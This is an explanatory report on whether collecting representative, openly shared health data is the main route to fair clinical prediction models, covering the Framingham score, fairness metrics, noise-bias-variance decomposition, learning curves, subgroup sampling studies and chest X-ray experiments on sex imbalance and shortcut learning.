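# Data collection and open health data as preconditions for fair machine learning in medicine

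## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The Framingham Risk Score is a clinical prediction model, a rule that estimates a patient's risk from facts about them. It uses facts such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes to estimate the chance of developing coronary heart disease within ten years. Newer models use machine learning, in which a computer program works out the rule from past cases, and can also draw on X-rays and whole hospital records. Both older and newer models often work better for some groups of patients than for others. Some people argue that the solution is mainly to collect data from patients missing from existing data and share it openly, rather than to use algorithms that correct a model after it is built. The history of the Framingham score seems at first to clearly support that view.

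### The Framingham score

Researchers began the Framingham Heart Study in Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1948. The first cohort had 5,209 men and women, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's page *Framingham Heart Study (FHS)*. In *The Framingham Heart Study and the epidemiology of cardiovascular disease*, Mahmood, Levy and colleagues describe a factory town of 28,000 middle-class residents, mostly of European origin, whose makeup made it seem representative of the United States in the 1940s. In 1998, Peter Wilson and colleagues published the Framingham risk score, with look-up tables that doctors could use to sort patients into low, intermediate and high risk. The study had enrolled its first cohort of ethnic minority residents, 507 people, only four years earlier.

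In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) report that the score's coefficients, the weights it attaches to each risk factor, gave inaccurate predictions for non-white populations. When other researchers kept the same risk factors but derived new coefficients from racially diverse cohorts, the predictions were about equally good across groups. Borza and colleagues conclude that the original gaps came from too few minority participants.

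The score did better in its first large test than this suggests. *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (2001) applied the Framingham formulas to six other cohorts, totaling 23,424 people. The formulas worked reasonably well for white and Black men and women, but overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Recalibration mostly corrected this. The researchers adjusted the formulas for how common the risk factors and the disease were in each population, without changing the weights. Grundy, D'Agostino and colleagues report in *Summary of National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Workshop on Cardiovascular Risk* that the weights mostly carried over, though high blood pressure mattered somewhat more in Black participants, especially women.

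A formula developed in one town was inaccurate elsewhere, but mainly in the overall level of risk. Correcting that level requires a few summary figures about the new population, while deriving new weights requires thousands of individual records. The later researchers who derived new weights fitted a separate model to each group instead of pooling everyone in one diverse dataset.

### How developers train and test a model

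Developers train a model on records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as blood pressure or an X-ray image, and the known outcome the model should learn to predict. A program adjusts the model's coefficients (a neural network may have millions) until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. Usually every patient counts equally, so a group with few records has little effect on the coefficients.

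The developers test the model on records they kept out of training. If those records come from the same hospital as the training data, a good result shows only that the model works on similar patients. Testing it on patients from elsewhere, as the 2001 team did with the Framingham formulas, is more demanding because it exposes the model to distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

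There are several ways to score the result, and they can conflict. The table shows a model that assigns a risk of either 60% or 20% to each patient in two invented groups of 100. Doctors act on a 60% risk, so patients assigned that risk count as flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60% risk) | 50 patients, 30 fall ill | 25 patients, 15 fall ill |
| Not flagged (20% risk) | 50 patients, 10 fall ill | 75 patients, 15 fall ill |
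| Disease rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 healthy, 33% | 10 of 70 healthy, 14% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 ill, 25% | 15 of 30 ill, 50% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom it misses. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) explains that false alarms use up tests and staff time and lead clinicians to ignore warnings, while patients whom the model misses go without preventive care. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual risk. Here it is exact in both groups, since 60% of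 the patients with a 60% prediction fall ill, as do 20% of those with a 20% prediction.

The invented model has nearly the same AUC and calibration in both groups, but it misses half of the ill patients in group B and a quarter of those in group A.

Choosing a better model would not remove this conflict unless its flags were never wrong. Suppose 60% of flags are correct in both groups, so that each group has two false alarms for every three ill patients flagged. If the model also finds the same fraction of ill patients in each group, the group with more disease gets more false alarms per hundred patients. That group also has fewer healthy patients per hundred, so its false positive rate is higher. Chakradeo and colleagues call the general result by its usual name, the impossibility theorem.

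Someone therefore has to choose what to equalise. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts the options by what the model is used for. When a model allocates scarce resources such as vaccines, one might want it to select equal proportions of each group (demographic parity). When it makes diagnoses, one might want it to catch the same share of the ill in every group (equal opportunity), or to have the same false-alarm rate in every group as well (equalized odds). The difference between two groups on the chosen measure is the performance gap. A small gap does not guarantee a good model, because making the model worse for the group it served better also narrows the gap, which is called levelling down. Many researchers therefore also report worst-group performance, which is how well a model does on the group it serves worst.

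Real scores show the same disagreement between measures. In 2023 the American Heart Association released PREVENT, a set of heart-risk equations that leaves race out of the inputs. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested it on 361,778 patients in Northern California in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*. They measured ranking with the C statistic, which is similar to the AUC but handles events that occur over time. For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the C statistic was 0.83 among Asian patients, 0.80 among Hispanic patients, 0.79 among white patients and 0.77 among Black patients. The groups ranked differently on calibration, where 1 is ideal and values below 1 mean that the equations predict too much disease. Calibration was 1.02 for Hispanic patients, 0.84 for Asian patients, 1.16 for Black patients and 1.18 for white patients.

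Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, found much the same in Southern California. The equations ranked white and Asian adults by risk almost equally well (0.76 and 0.77), but average predicted risk was 0.84 times the observed rate for white adults and 1.18 times for Asian adults. White people made up nearly four-fifths of the data behind PREVENT and Asian people about 3%, but no one could have predicted these results from those shares. The ranking figures should be read with some caution, because a group with a wider spread of risk is easier to rank.

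### Correcting a model without new patients

Debiasing means changing a model's training or its outputs, without new patient data, to narrow a performance gap. Debiasing methods fall into three families, which differ in when the developer intervenes.

Before training, a developer can change how much each existing record counts. A team with few photographs of moles on dark skin might show each of them to its skin-cancer classifier five times as often as the other photographs. During training, the developer can change the goal. A chest X-ray model is normally trained to make the fewest errors overall, but the team could add a penalty whenever it misses more pneumonia in women than in men, or minimise the error rate of whichever group has the highest. After training, the developer can leave the model unchanged and adjust how its output is used. A hospital might lower the alert threshold of a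 heart-attack model for women until it misses the same proportion of heart attacks in women as in men.

Recalibrating the Framingham formulas looks like the last of these methods, but it is a borderline case because the researchers needed figures from the new populations. All these methods can have drawbacks. Feng and colleagues warn that a model may reach equal error rates by becoming less accurate for the better-served group, and Borza and colleagues note that corrections after training can severely reduce accuracy.

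### What "representative" can mean

People who ask for representative data may be asking for any of several things, and a dataset can have one without the others.

This report uses "representativeness" in its most literal sense, which is that each group's share of the dataset matches its share of the population the model will serve. Borza and colleagues measure it as the dataset's distance from the target shares. If the target is 30% male and 70% young, and a dataset turns out 25% male and 60% young, the distance is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The Framingham investigators set a similar target in 2003, when they recruited a second minority cohort to be a tenth the size of their new main cohort, and they met it with 410 people.

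The second meaning is having enough patients from each group to learn from, which depends on their number rather than their share of the data. Yan and colleagues count Asian people as underrepresented in the PREVENT data because they make up 3% of the data but 6% of the US population. But 3% of more than three million is 83,602 people, sixteen times the whole original Framingham cohort. Experiments often fail to separate the two meanings because they hold a training set's total size fixed and vary the part that comes from one group (its subgroup allocation), so share and number change together.

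Matching shares also depends on how the groups are defined. Within the "Asian" category in Yan and colleagues' study, PREVENT was almost perfectly calibrated for Asian Indian patients (0.99) but predicted far too much disease for Chinese patients (0.73).

A third meaning is coverage of the conditions in which doctors will use the model, including the hospitals, the makes of scanner and the stages of disease. A dataset can mirror a country's population and still come from one hospital with one brand of scanner. Chakradeo and colleagues mention that the Framingham score overestimated coronary risk among British men too, where differences in country, habits and medical care may matter as much as ancestry.

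### Degrees of openness

Access to health data ranges from fully open to closed. Anyone can download fully open data. Under registered access, researchers identify themselves, usually take a short course on handling patient data, and sign an agreement not to misuse it. In this report, "open health data" covers both, provided that access costs little and the data is de-identified, meaning that details that could reveal who a patient is have been removed or made less precise. Secure research environments are more restrictive, because approved researchers must analyse the data on the owner's computers and cannot download it. Most hospital records are not available to outsiders in any of these ways.

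Framingham's position on this scale has changed over time. According to NHLBI, the study gave outside researchers free use of massive tables of its measurements in 1968, when many of them had no computer to process such data. Today researchers request the datasets from a repository.

Six datasets come up again and again in the research on fairness:

- MIMIC holds records from one Boston hospital, mainly of intensive-care patients, with a companion set of chest X-rays, and requires registration and training.
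- eICU holds intensive-care records from more than 200 US hospitals, on similar terms.
- CheXpert is a collection of over 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital, open to researchers who register.
- NIH ChestX-ray14 is a free download of over 100,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health's own hospital, with labels for 14 findings.
- UK Biobank follows about half a million British volunteers, with genetic data and scans, and approved researchers now do most of their work on its own platform.
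- All of Us is a US government programme that aims to enrol a million people, with special effort to recruit groups that earlier research left out, and keeps individual records inside a secure environment.

### The claim in four steps

The case for open, representative data is a chain of separate claims. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third would want to spend money on recruiting patients instead of opening archives.

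1. Performance gaps come largely from the data. The obvious version is that a group has too few patients in the training set. There are rival explanations: the available tests may simply predict less well in one group, a possibility that Chen, Johansson and Sontag built into their statistical account of unfairness in 2018, or the records themselves may be wrong. An outcome that doctors record less reliably for one group produces label bias, and a sensor that misreads one group produces measurement bias. More records with the same fault would repeat it.

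2. Changing the data works better than debiasing. A fair comparison has to look at worst-group performance as well as the gap, or levelling down will pass for success. It also has to ask what each option costs, since reweighting takes an afternoon and recruiting patients can take years.

3. The data that would help already exists, and its holders do not share it. This fails if nobody ever examined the missing patients or wrote down the results. It also fails if the records are available and developers keep using the familiar datasets anyway.

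4. The gains from sharing exceed the risks. The main risk is re-identification, working out which person a de-identified record belongs to, and Seastedt and colleagues, who argued in 2022 for sharing more health data, think it small beside the harm of models that fail the patients left out. The gains have to reach those patients for the comparison to come out that way, and the people who carry the privacy risk may not be the ones who benefit.

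## Statistical theory: how sample size and noise produce unequal error

Statistical theory partly supports the idea that performance gaps come from missing patients. A model may perform poorly for a group because it was trained on too few of that group's patients, and then adding more will help. But the records may also omit something that matters more for that group, or the model may be too simple to capture how the disease behaves in those patients. In either case, recruiting thousands more patients might barely narrow the gap.

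### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separated these causes by using a standard statistical decomposition to split each group's error into noise, bias and variance.

The split is easiest to follow when the model predicts a number. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay, and imagine that it trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of past patients. Now take all the patients who share one particular chart. Their stays still differ, and the best anyone can do from the chart is to predict their average stay, say 6 days. The trained models disagree with each other too, because each learned from different patients. Call the average of their predictions the typical prediction, and say it is 7 days. The error that one model makes on one patient then breaks into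 three pieces:

outcome − prediction = (outcome − best) + (best − typical) + (typical − prediction)

Square both sides and average over many patients and many training samples. The cross terms vanish, because outcomes average out to the best prediction, the models' predictions average out to the typical one, and a new patient's stay has nothing to do with which past patients a model learned from. That leaves:

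average squared error = average of (outcome − best)² + (best − typical)² + average of (typical − prediction)²

These terms are, in order, noise, bias and variance. Noise is the spread of outcomes among patients whose recorded data are identical. Only new information about each patient, such as an additional blood test, reduces it. Bias is the error that remains when predictions are averaged over many possible training samples, and the usual remedy is a more flexible model. Bias in this sense is unrelated to prejudice or label bias. Variance reflects how much a prediction depends on which patients are in the training sample. It is the one term of the three that shrinks as patients are added.

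In the example the bias is (6 − 7)², or 1. Suppose that stays vary around 6 days with a standard deviation of 2 days in both groups, so the noise is 4, and that the models' predictions vary around 7 days with a standard deviation of 1 day for group A and 3 days for group B, which has fewer patients. Adding noise, bias and variance gives an error of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 for group A and 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 for group B. The whole gap comes from variance, so this hospital should recruit more patients from group B.

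Averaging over all the patients in each group gives the general formula:

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

The differences can have opposite signs, so a small gap may result from two large differences that cancel. The split also works for yes-or-no predictions, but noise and variance are then weighted. If most of the trained models miss the best possible prediction for a patient, variance reduces the error, because the models that disagree with the majority make that best prediction.

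### When noise differs between groups

Suppose even the best possible predictions from the available records are wrong for 10% of group A and 14% of group B. Chen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that no model can then close the gap unless someone adds information about the patients or accepts extra bias or variance.

The proof takes two lines. If the gap is zero, the formula rearranges to:

noise B − noise A = (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)

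The left side is 4 percentage points. The best possible model has no bias and no variance, so the right side is zero and the model cannot satisfy the equation. Any model that satisfies it must have 4 points more bias and variance for group A than for group B. The least harmful way to do this is to worsen the predictions for group A until 14% of them are wrong, which is called levelling down.

Chen and colleagues argue that most debiasing methods exchange a difference in noise for a difference in bias or variance. They think this makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and there is nothing further to measure. Some methods equalise error by randomising part of the output, which adds variance for one group. Chen and colleagues consider this ethically unjustifiable for tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

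Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unobserved variables, so it is not a fixed property of a group of patients. A gap in error between groups that comes from noise is still a problem with the data, but reducing it requires measuring more variables for each patient. An open archive with ten times as many patients and the same few measurements would not change the gap.

### Learning curves

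A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of records it learned from. For many kinds of algorithm the curve eventually follows a simple rule:

error = a·n^(−b) + floor

Each group has its own curve, where n is the number of records, a sets how much error a small sample adds, and b sets how quickly that error falls as n grows. The floor is the error that remains with unlimited data, which consists of the noise plus the model's remaining bias.

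Suppose group A has so many patients that its error has settled at its floor of 10%. Group B has 400 patients, a floor of 14%, and a curve with a = 2 and b = 0.5, so quadrupling the number of patients halves the error above the floor.

| Patients from group B | Error above the floor | Total error, group B | Gap with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 points | 24% | 14 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 19% | 9 points |
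| 10,000 | 2 points | 16% | 6 points |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 15% | 5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 14% | 4 points |

Adding the first 1,200 extra patients reduces the gap by 5 points, and adding the last 30,000 in the table reduces it by 1. The remaining 4 points are the difference between the error floors, which recruiting more patients cannot remove.

Chen and colleagues found both kinds of gap outside medicine. They used US census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. Their fitted curves suggested that about 4 percentage points of that gap would remain with unlimited data, along with an 8-point gap in false positive rates. They also predicted the ratings in book reviews, only 18% of which were about female authors. The model did much worse on those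 reviews, but the fitted curves for the two groups levelled off at almost the same error, so they concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books might remove the gap entirely.

Estimates of floors may be unreliable. When Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known noise, curves fitted to smaller samples did not estimate that noise accurately. A floor also combines noise with leftover bias, so the hospital cannot tell from it whether it needs new measurements or a better model. Borza and colleagues raise a similar objection to the whole decomposition, because identifying the dominant cause requires a comparison with the best possible model, which is often impractical to compute.

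A learning curve is more dependable for the narrower question of whether the next few hundred patients would help. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes how to draw one for a single group. The developers keep everyone else's records fixed, add a random sample of the group's patients, retrain the model and measure its performance on that group. They repeat this with several samples of each size and plot the averages. If performance is still rising at the largest sample size, recruiting more patients from the group is worth considering.

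The sample size needed depends on the algorithm as well as the patients. *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* drew learning curves for 16 clinical datasets, most with between 500 and 50,000 records. The performance of logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted risk factors, usually levelled off at much smaller samples than that of more complex algorithms. This makes small groups hard to serve, because a simple model may be biased for them and a flexible one needs more of their records than the hospital has.

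Group averages can also hide how imprecise an individual's prediction is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, examined the sample size needed for "fair and precise" models of yes-or-no outcomes. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) did the same for continuous outcomes in a later part of the series. They note that existing guidance on models for continuous outcomes aims to prevent overfitting and estimate population-level figures accurately, but doesn't explicitly address the precision of predictions. A model can meet those aims and still give some patients predictions with very wide margins of error.

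### Intensive-care patients in Boston

Chen and colleagues' main medical test used notes on 25,879 adults who had stayed in intensive care for more than 48 hours. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston intensive-care dataset. A logistic regression predicted death in hospital from how often the 10,000 most common words appeared in notes from the first 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.81.

The model had the lowest error rate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the data, and the highest for patients recorded as "Other", who made up about 15%. White patients, at 71% of the data, fell in between. Chen and colleagues then sorted patients by topic, using the words in their notes, and found much larger differences between the groups within some kinds of illness.

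| Group | Patients in the dataset | Died in hospital | Error, cancer patients | Error, cardiac patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% | 3.8% |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% | 5.3% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

Group size explains little of the difference in error between groups. Death rates explain some of it, since a model that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong about 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 18.4% of those recorded as "Other". But Black and Hispanic patients died at nearly the same rate, and among patients with cancer, the actual model's error was twice as high for Black patients as for Hispanic patients.

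When Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set, some gaps between groups narrowed. They estimated that more records would not reduce error for cancer patients, and recommended adding laboratory results and a fuller medical history, which is the remedy for noise in their theory. The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern because the dataset included only 583 Asian patients. A test set with a fifth of the records held fewer than 120 of them, and only some had cancer.

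### How one group's records help another

A model's accuracy for one group can depend on other groups' records as well as that group's own. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of two groups in preliminary tests, error rose for both because each model lacked the other group's data.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, built this into the learning curve by adding a term for the total sample:

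error for group g = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + floor

Here n_g is the number of records from the group, and n is the number from all patients. σ measures how much the group depends on its own records, and τ measures how much it gains from records of any group. If each group has its own model, τ is zero. If the groups do not differ in any way that matters for the prediction, σ is zero and the mix of patients is irrelevant.

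Most medical problems probably lie in between, and one of Rolf and colleagues' examples closely fits the Framingham score. Suppose each risk factor has the same weight in both groups, but one group has a higher overall level of risk. Records from both groups help to estimate the weights, while only the group's own records help to estimate its level of risk. The error in estimating that level shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/n_g. This is why recalibration, which needs only a modest amount of local information, corrected most of the Framingham score's errors.

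The model also gives the mix of patients that minimises error across the whole population for a training set of fixed size. Each group's ideal share is proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, σ is equal in both groups, and p = 1. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.32 and 0.95, so the smaller group should supply 0.32/(0.32 + 0.95), or 25% of the records. Its ideal share exceeds 10% because an extra record reduces a group's error more when the group has few records. Even a developer who cared only about average accuracy would therefore recruit more patients from the smaller group than a representative sample contains.

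Weighting the existing minority records more heavily is an imperfect substitute for collecting more. If a developer gives 20 patients the weight of 200, the balance between groups is right on average, but the model depends heavily on the peculiarities of those 20 people, which increases variance. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting helped most when a group's share of the training set was very small, but it helped less than starting with a well-chosen mix.

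Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, including one of skin lesion photographs to be classified as benign or malignant. For patients aged 55 and over, error appeared to depend only on the number of photographs from that age group. For younger patients, photographs from both age groups reduced error. Overall error rose sharply when less than a fifth of the training set came from older patients, but was fairly stable across the middle range of mixes. A developer working in that range could include a larger share of photographs from whichever group had the higher error without raising overall error much.

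Estimates fitted to a pilot sample are too unstable to plan recruitment around. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to choose the best mix for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share for one type of book ranged from almost nothing to 82%. On average, these mixes still gave better worst-group performance than matching the population's mix or splitting the sample equally.

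Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found the same instability and fitted straight lines instead. They studied models trained on a general dataset and then retrained on a smaller one. Such a model first converts each image into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a prediction. They proved that if patients with the same diagnosis produce nearly the same distribution of numbers in both groups, changing the mix of groups in the data used to retrain the final layer can do little to help either group in particular.

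Their results from retraining whole models fit this explanation fairly well. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in MIMIC's chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's initial performance on it reliably predicted whether more images from that group would help, though developers commonly use both as signs that they need to collect more.

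### One model for groups that differ

Hospitals usually want one model for everyone, but a risk factor sometimes matters more in one group than another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyzes a single linear model that serves two such groups. The model must compromise between the weights that would be best for each group. With limited data, the developer misestimates the intended compromise, which can raise one group's error and lower the other's even if overall error hardly changes.

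The best sampling plan depends on whether the developer already knows how the inputs are distributed in each group. If a hospital has full records of age, blood pressure and other inputs for each group, and lacks only the outcomes, it should collect more outcomes from the group that counts for more in its objective and whose inputs vary more. Fallah and colleagues find that if the hospital has to learn the inputs' distribution from the same sample, and the groups are very different, it should sample them in more equal numbers.

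Variance depends mainly on how many records a group has, but the group's share of the records also matters when one inflexible model serves groups that differ. Ordinary training counts every patient equally, so the model fits the larger group more closely. Making the dataset ten times bigger with the same shares does not change this. The race-free PREVENT equations may be an example. Their data included enough Asian people to estimate a few dozen weights, but at 3% of the total, those people would have had little influence on the fit even if risk factors work differently for them.

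### Matching the population or equalising error

Borza and colleagues argue that representativeness and equal error can pull directly against each other. Their theorem concerns about the simplest model possible, which flags every patient whose score passes a cut-off. The score might be one laboratory value or the output of a larger model. Noise with standard deviation σ blurs the link between score and outcome, and the developer estimates the right cut-off for each group from that group's n patients. An average of n such noisy values typically misses the truth by √(2/π)·σ/√n, so the expected gap between group 0 and group 1 is:

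√(2/π) · (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

The constant √(2/π) is about 0.80. Suppose noise is 1 in both groups and a dataset of 1,000 patients matches a population that is 90% group 0. Group 0 then has 900 patients and an expected error of 0.80/30, or about 0.027, while group 1 has 100 patients and an expected error of 0.80/10, or about 0.080. Ten times as many patients in the same proportions would reduce the gap from about 0.053 to about 0.017.

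The gap is zero only when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². If the noise is equal, the two groups need equal numbers of patients, regardless of their shares of the population. If the noise in one group's labels has twice the standard deviation, that group needs four times as many patients, so a sample of 1,000 must be split 200 to 800. With that difference in noise, a representative sample from a hospital whose patients are split evenly between the groups would produce a model with unequal error.

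The proof measures error as the distance between the learned cut-off and the true one, which leaves out noise in Chen and colleagues' sense. In the 200-to-800 example, the two cut-offs would be equally accurate on average, but predictions for the noisier group would still be wrong more often. The theorem equalises only the part of the error that comes from small samples, and Proposition 1 still applies to the rest. The proof also gives each group its own cut-off, learned only from its own patients, so neither group benefits from the other's records as it would in Rolf and colleagues' model.

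The best mix of patients to recruit depends on the goal. Suppose a study can recruit 1,000 patients from two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population, with equal noise in both. A representative dataset would have 900 patients from the larger group and 100 from the smaller. Rolf and colleagues' formula with p = 1 gives the lowest overall error at 750 and 250, while Borza and colleagues' formula gives equal error at 500 and 500. The method for choosing group sizes in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) does not always move groups toward the same size, because it aims for whatever mix should improve performance. People who ask for representative data in order to get fair models may therefore be asking for the wrong mix, although representative data has other uses, such as estimating how common a disease is.

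### Sampling experiments on intensive-care records

Borza and colleagues tested the relationship on 48,612 eICU records, with a model that predicted recovery in intensive care. They built training sets of 2,000 records each, varying one group's share from none to all, separately for ethnicity, age and gender.

In samples drawn at random from the whole pool, a group's AUC generally rose or held steady as its share grew, though the improvement was often small. Age was the only characteristic for which some mix gave both groups the same AUC. For ethnicity and gender, the same group had the higher AUC at every mix, even when almost all the records came from the other group. Some of this gap may reflect a wider spread of risk in one group, as with the PREVENT rankings.

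Borza and colleagues got a worse result when they built the datasets one hospital at a time, as a real study would. For ethnicity and gender, raising one group's share of the dataset above its share of the test data made the model worse for everyone. Two different ways of choosing hospitals gave much the same result, so they attribute it to the hospital-by-hospital procedure. This is likely because only a few hospitals have an unusual mix of patients, and a dataset drawn mostly from those hospitals also reflects their equipment, practices and kinds of illness.

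Across the datasets tested, more representative training data rarely produced fairer models. An algorithm that kept adding records from whichever group currently had the lower AUC often produced a training set with a higher proportion of the majority group than the population has, contrary to what most advocates of representative data would expect.

A more flexible model sometimes reduced unequal error when changing the mix of groups in the training data did little. Borza and colleagues showed this on three datasets from outside medicine, using models that combine many small decision trees. On census income data, each group's share of the training set hardly mattered except near 0% or 100%. Using more and deeper trees generally narrowed the gaps between men and women in AUC, false positives and false negatives. Overall accuracy usually improved too, and fell somewhat only in the most complex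 models. Extra complexity also tended to narrow gaps on data about law students and crime rates, though in a couple of comparisons it made no significant difference.

In Chen and colleagues' terms, the simpler models were biased, and adding flexibility removed some of that bias without sacrificing one group's accuracy or recruiting more people. But the census dataset had over 46,000 people. A hospital with a few hundred patients from a minority group can add less flexibility before the increase in variance outweighs the reduction in bias.

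### Correct labels and a single source

All these results assume that the recorded outcome is correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. Rolf and colleagues warn that if the people who label the data systematically misrepresent a group, choosing the mix of groups that best predicts those labels would not serve the real goal. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, a model trained on more women's records gets better at predicting the doctors' diagnoses. Its learning curve shows error falling, but cases that both the doctors and the model miss are counted as correct.

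Chen and colleagues also assume that new records come from the same source as the old ones. They consider this realistic when, for instance, a hospital has many unlabelled records and pays experts to label more of them. Adding data from other sources can make a model worse, as the skin-lesion photographs show. Of 16,965 training images, 7,401 (44%) came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Rolf and colleagues trained one model on all the images and another without that study, then tested both on images from the remaining studies. Leaving the study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905.

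## Experiments that change who is in the training set

The most direct way to test whether a group's share of the training data matters is to change that share and retrain the model. A researcher with a large collection of chest X-rays might build five training sets of 10,000 images each, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images. The researcher trains the same kind of network on each set, then tests all five models on the same women and the same men. Repeating the procedure with new random samples shows how much the results vary by chance.

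Comparing women's results across the five models shows how much women's share of the training data affects performance on women. This effect is easy to confuse with the performance gap at a given mix of women and men, which comes from comparing the two groups under a single model. Performance on women can depend strongly on the mix and still be worse than performance on men at every mix.

### Women's share of chest X-rays

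In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the sex of the patients in training sets drawn from NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data, each with 48,568 NIH images or 27,147 CheXpert images, and tried three network designs. They gave the male and female sets the same number of images of each disease, so that a model trained on men could not do badly on women merely because it had seen fewer cases.

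Networks trained on images of only one sex had a lower AUC on the other. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC across the 14 diseases was still significantly lower than with an even split. With an even split, the AUC for each sex was about as high as when all the images came from that sex, so replacing half of the women's images with men's did not detectably lower the AUC for women.

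Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that people who build medical datasets should prioritize diversity. But women already account for 43.5% of the images in the NIH dataset and about 40% of those in CheXpert. Both figures are closer to 50% than to the 25% at which the experiment found harm, so women's share probably explains little of the gap in models trained on either dataset as it stands.

Some of the gaps in this experiment had no obvious connection with the ratio of men to women in the training set. A network trained only on women was still better at finding pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest, in men. Other researchers suggested that this was because breast tissue hides part of the lungs. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested that explanation on the same two datasets in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023).

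Weng and colleagues changed how the training images were chosen by taking one X-ray per patient, preferring one that showed the disease. Some patients in the NIH dataset had a single X-ray and one had 184, so a few patients could otherwise dominate both training and testing. The researchers then trained a separate network for each disease, with women supplying 0%, 50% or 100% of the images.

The mix of men and women in the training set strongly affected the results for some diseases. If it were the only cause of the performance gaps between the sexes, men would do better under the model trained only on men, and women under the one trained only on women. Most combinations of disease and dataset did not follow that pattern. For pneumothorax, men did better at every mix in the NIH data, but women did better in CheXpert.

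Cutting off the bottom two-fifths of every X-ray, which removed the breasts, slightly lowered performance for both sexes and did not close the gap. Anatomy is also a hard way to explain the reversal between datasets, since women's bodies do not differ that much between Maryland and California hospitals. Weng and colleagues then trained pneumothorax models on each dataset and tested them on both. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever dataset the model was trained on. At least for this disease, the gap seemed to come from the test images or their labels.

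### Repeat patients, wrong labels and chest drains

Both studies found that the mix of sexes in the training set can affect results, and they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly compared results for one sex across different mixes, while Weng and colleagues mainly compared the two sexes at each mix.

Larrazabal and colleagues used repeated X-rays of the same patients and equalised the number of diseased images between the sexes, while Weng and colleagues let disease rates differ between men and women, as they do in the hospitals. These differences in sampling could lead to different results.

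Label errors add to the problem, because in both datasets software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist writes only that nothing has changed in a patient with a known pneumothorax, the software may label the chest healthy. Patients with many X-rays probably have more of these errors, and choosing diseased images where possible avoids some of them. When Weng and colleagues picked each patient's image at random instead, measured performance fell considerably, especially on the NIH data.

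Wrong labels in the test set can create a gap between groups that no training mix would remove. Suppose the labelling software records 10% of ill women and 5% of ill men as healthy. Even a model that made no mistakes would then appear to raise more false alarms among women.

Weng and colleagues could not identify what differed between the two datasets. A year later, in *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a likely answer in chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. They grouped X-rays that the model represented similarly and examined the groups with the best and worst predictions. Among patients with a pneumothorax, drains were unusually common in the best group and unusually rare in the worst. The model predicted pneumothorax with more confidence when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the condition. It had partly learned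 to recognise the treatment, which is an example of shortcut learning.

Among patients with a pneumothorax in the NIH images, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain, so the shortcut worked better for men with the condition. In CheXpert, about half of both men and women with a pneumothorax had a drain, but so did 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without a pneumothorax, so the shortcut would cause more false alarms in men in that dataset. This fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues found.

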